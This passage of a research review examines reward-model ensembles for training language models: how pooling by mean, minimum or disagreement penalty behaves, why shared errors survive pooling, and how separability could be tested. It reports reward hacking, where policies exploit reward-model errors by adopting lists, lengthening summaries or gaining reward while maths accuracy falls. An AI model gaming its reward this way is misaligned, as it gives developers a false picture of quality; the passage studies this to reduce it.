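| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
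| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Reward models pretrained separately make more varied errors than those that share pretraining, so averaging them helps more. The mean was usually best or close to best among the pooling formulas tested, while the minimum was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that give one shared network several scoring heads, train small add-ons or average the parameters of several reward models. The add-ons protected better than separate heads against reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. In image inpainting, where a model fills in missing parts of a picture, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) got its best results across benchmarks by averaging the preference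 choices of several reward models. It attributes this to biases cancelling out, such as those towards particular brightness levels or colour schemes.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their chatbot data used a list format. After they trained a chatbot against an ensemble of reward models, roughly half of its responses did. Summaries doubled in length, except those from models trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and included fewer numbers. The reward models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, probably because they extrapolated in the same way to responses unlike their training data.

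This is an example of the Pareto condition. If every reward model in an ensemble scores a list above a plain answer, so does the mean, minimum or maximum of their scores. Pooling in these ways therefore preserves a preference for lists that everyone shares, but it also preserves the mistake when every reward model overrates lists.

We cannot determine from the members' scores alone whether a common bonus for lists is part of the true quality or part of the judges' error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding a bonus h(y) to the true quality in their model and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer to a maths problem.

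Low disagreement doesn't guarantee quality either. Suppose five judges have a shared error with variance 1 and separate errors with variance 0.1. The average variance of their scores for the same response is 0.08, but their mean has an error variance of 1.02. Swapping the two variances raises disagreement to 0.80 and lowers the error variance of the mean to 0.30. A penalty on disagreement would be ten times as large in the second case, even though the mean is much more accurate.

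In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four real judges was about as good as averaging 1.5 independent ones. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise looks like an error shared by all four. They also compared six rules for choosing among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. The mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 10%, and the other rules, including the best single judge, the minimum and a penalty on disagreement, did so for 7.5% to 10.8%. None of the other rules had a statistically clear difference from the mean. Used alone, the five judges did 2.8 percentage points worse on average than their mean.

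*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* observed the same limit during training. With four language models as evaluators, the policy's accuracy on maths problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. Adding members brings the mean closer to the true reward only to the extent that their errors cancel.

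These results do not show how to pool the preferences of people with different values. Researchers can check an ensemble against the correct answers to maths problems, but there is no correct answer to how much a warm tone should count. A test of pooling across people has to use their own judgments as the standard.

### Measuring a property before and after pooling

Some experiments come close to such a test. Nasipuri and colleagues counted how often a fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference, and Dong and colleagues measured what is lost by fitting a single score to pooled choices. The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues changed the set of options, but it compared newly trained models and used simulated people. Testing separability would require responses that vary one attribute at a time.

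A developer could write four versions of each response, combining a warm or curt tone with accurate or inaccurate content. The same annotators would compare all the versions, repeating some comparisons, and could declare ties. The developer could then estimate how tone and accuracy interact in an annotator's choices. To test menu independence, the annotators would also choose between the same two responses with and without a third option.

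The developer would then train a reward model for each annotator and a pooled model for each way of pooling, and repeat the measurements on them. The individual models are needed as a control, because if an annotator separates tone from accuracy but their own reward model does not, the property was lost during training, before any pooling. The mix of compared responses also has to stay the same, since the result of label pooling depends on it.

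The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Suppose warmth adds 1 to an annotator's reward for inaccurate responses and 2 for accurate ones. For this difference to be two standard errors above zero, the annotator must compare warmer and less warm responses about 58 times when both are inaccurate and about 58 times when both are accurate. The developer can spread these comparisons over many prompts, but only by assuming that warmth has the same value in all of them. Showing that an annotator is indifferent between two responses takes even more data. If the annotator picks each response half the time, it takes about 384 answers to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is within 5 percentage points of 50%.

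The test is easy to run on ensembles, because a reward model outputs its scores directly and without noise. Scoring the four versions of one response with five reward models takes 20 evaluations. The developer can then calculate the interaction between tone and accuracy for each model and for the ensemble's mean, minimum and variance-penalised score. With enough responses, this would show whether the interactions that taking the minimum can create in theory are large in real reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues have released the separately pretrained models from which they built their ensembles, so other researchers could start from those.
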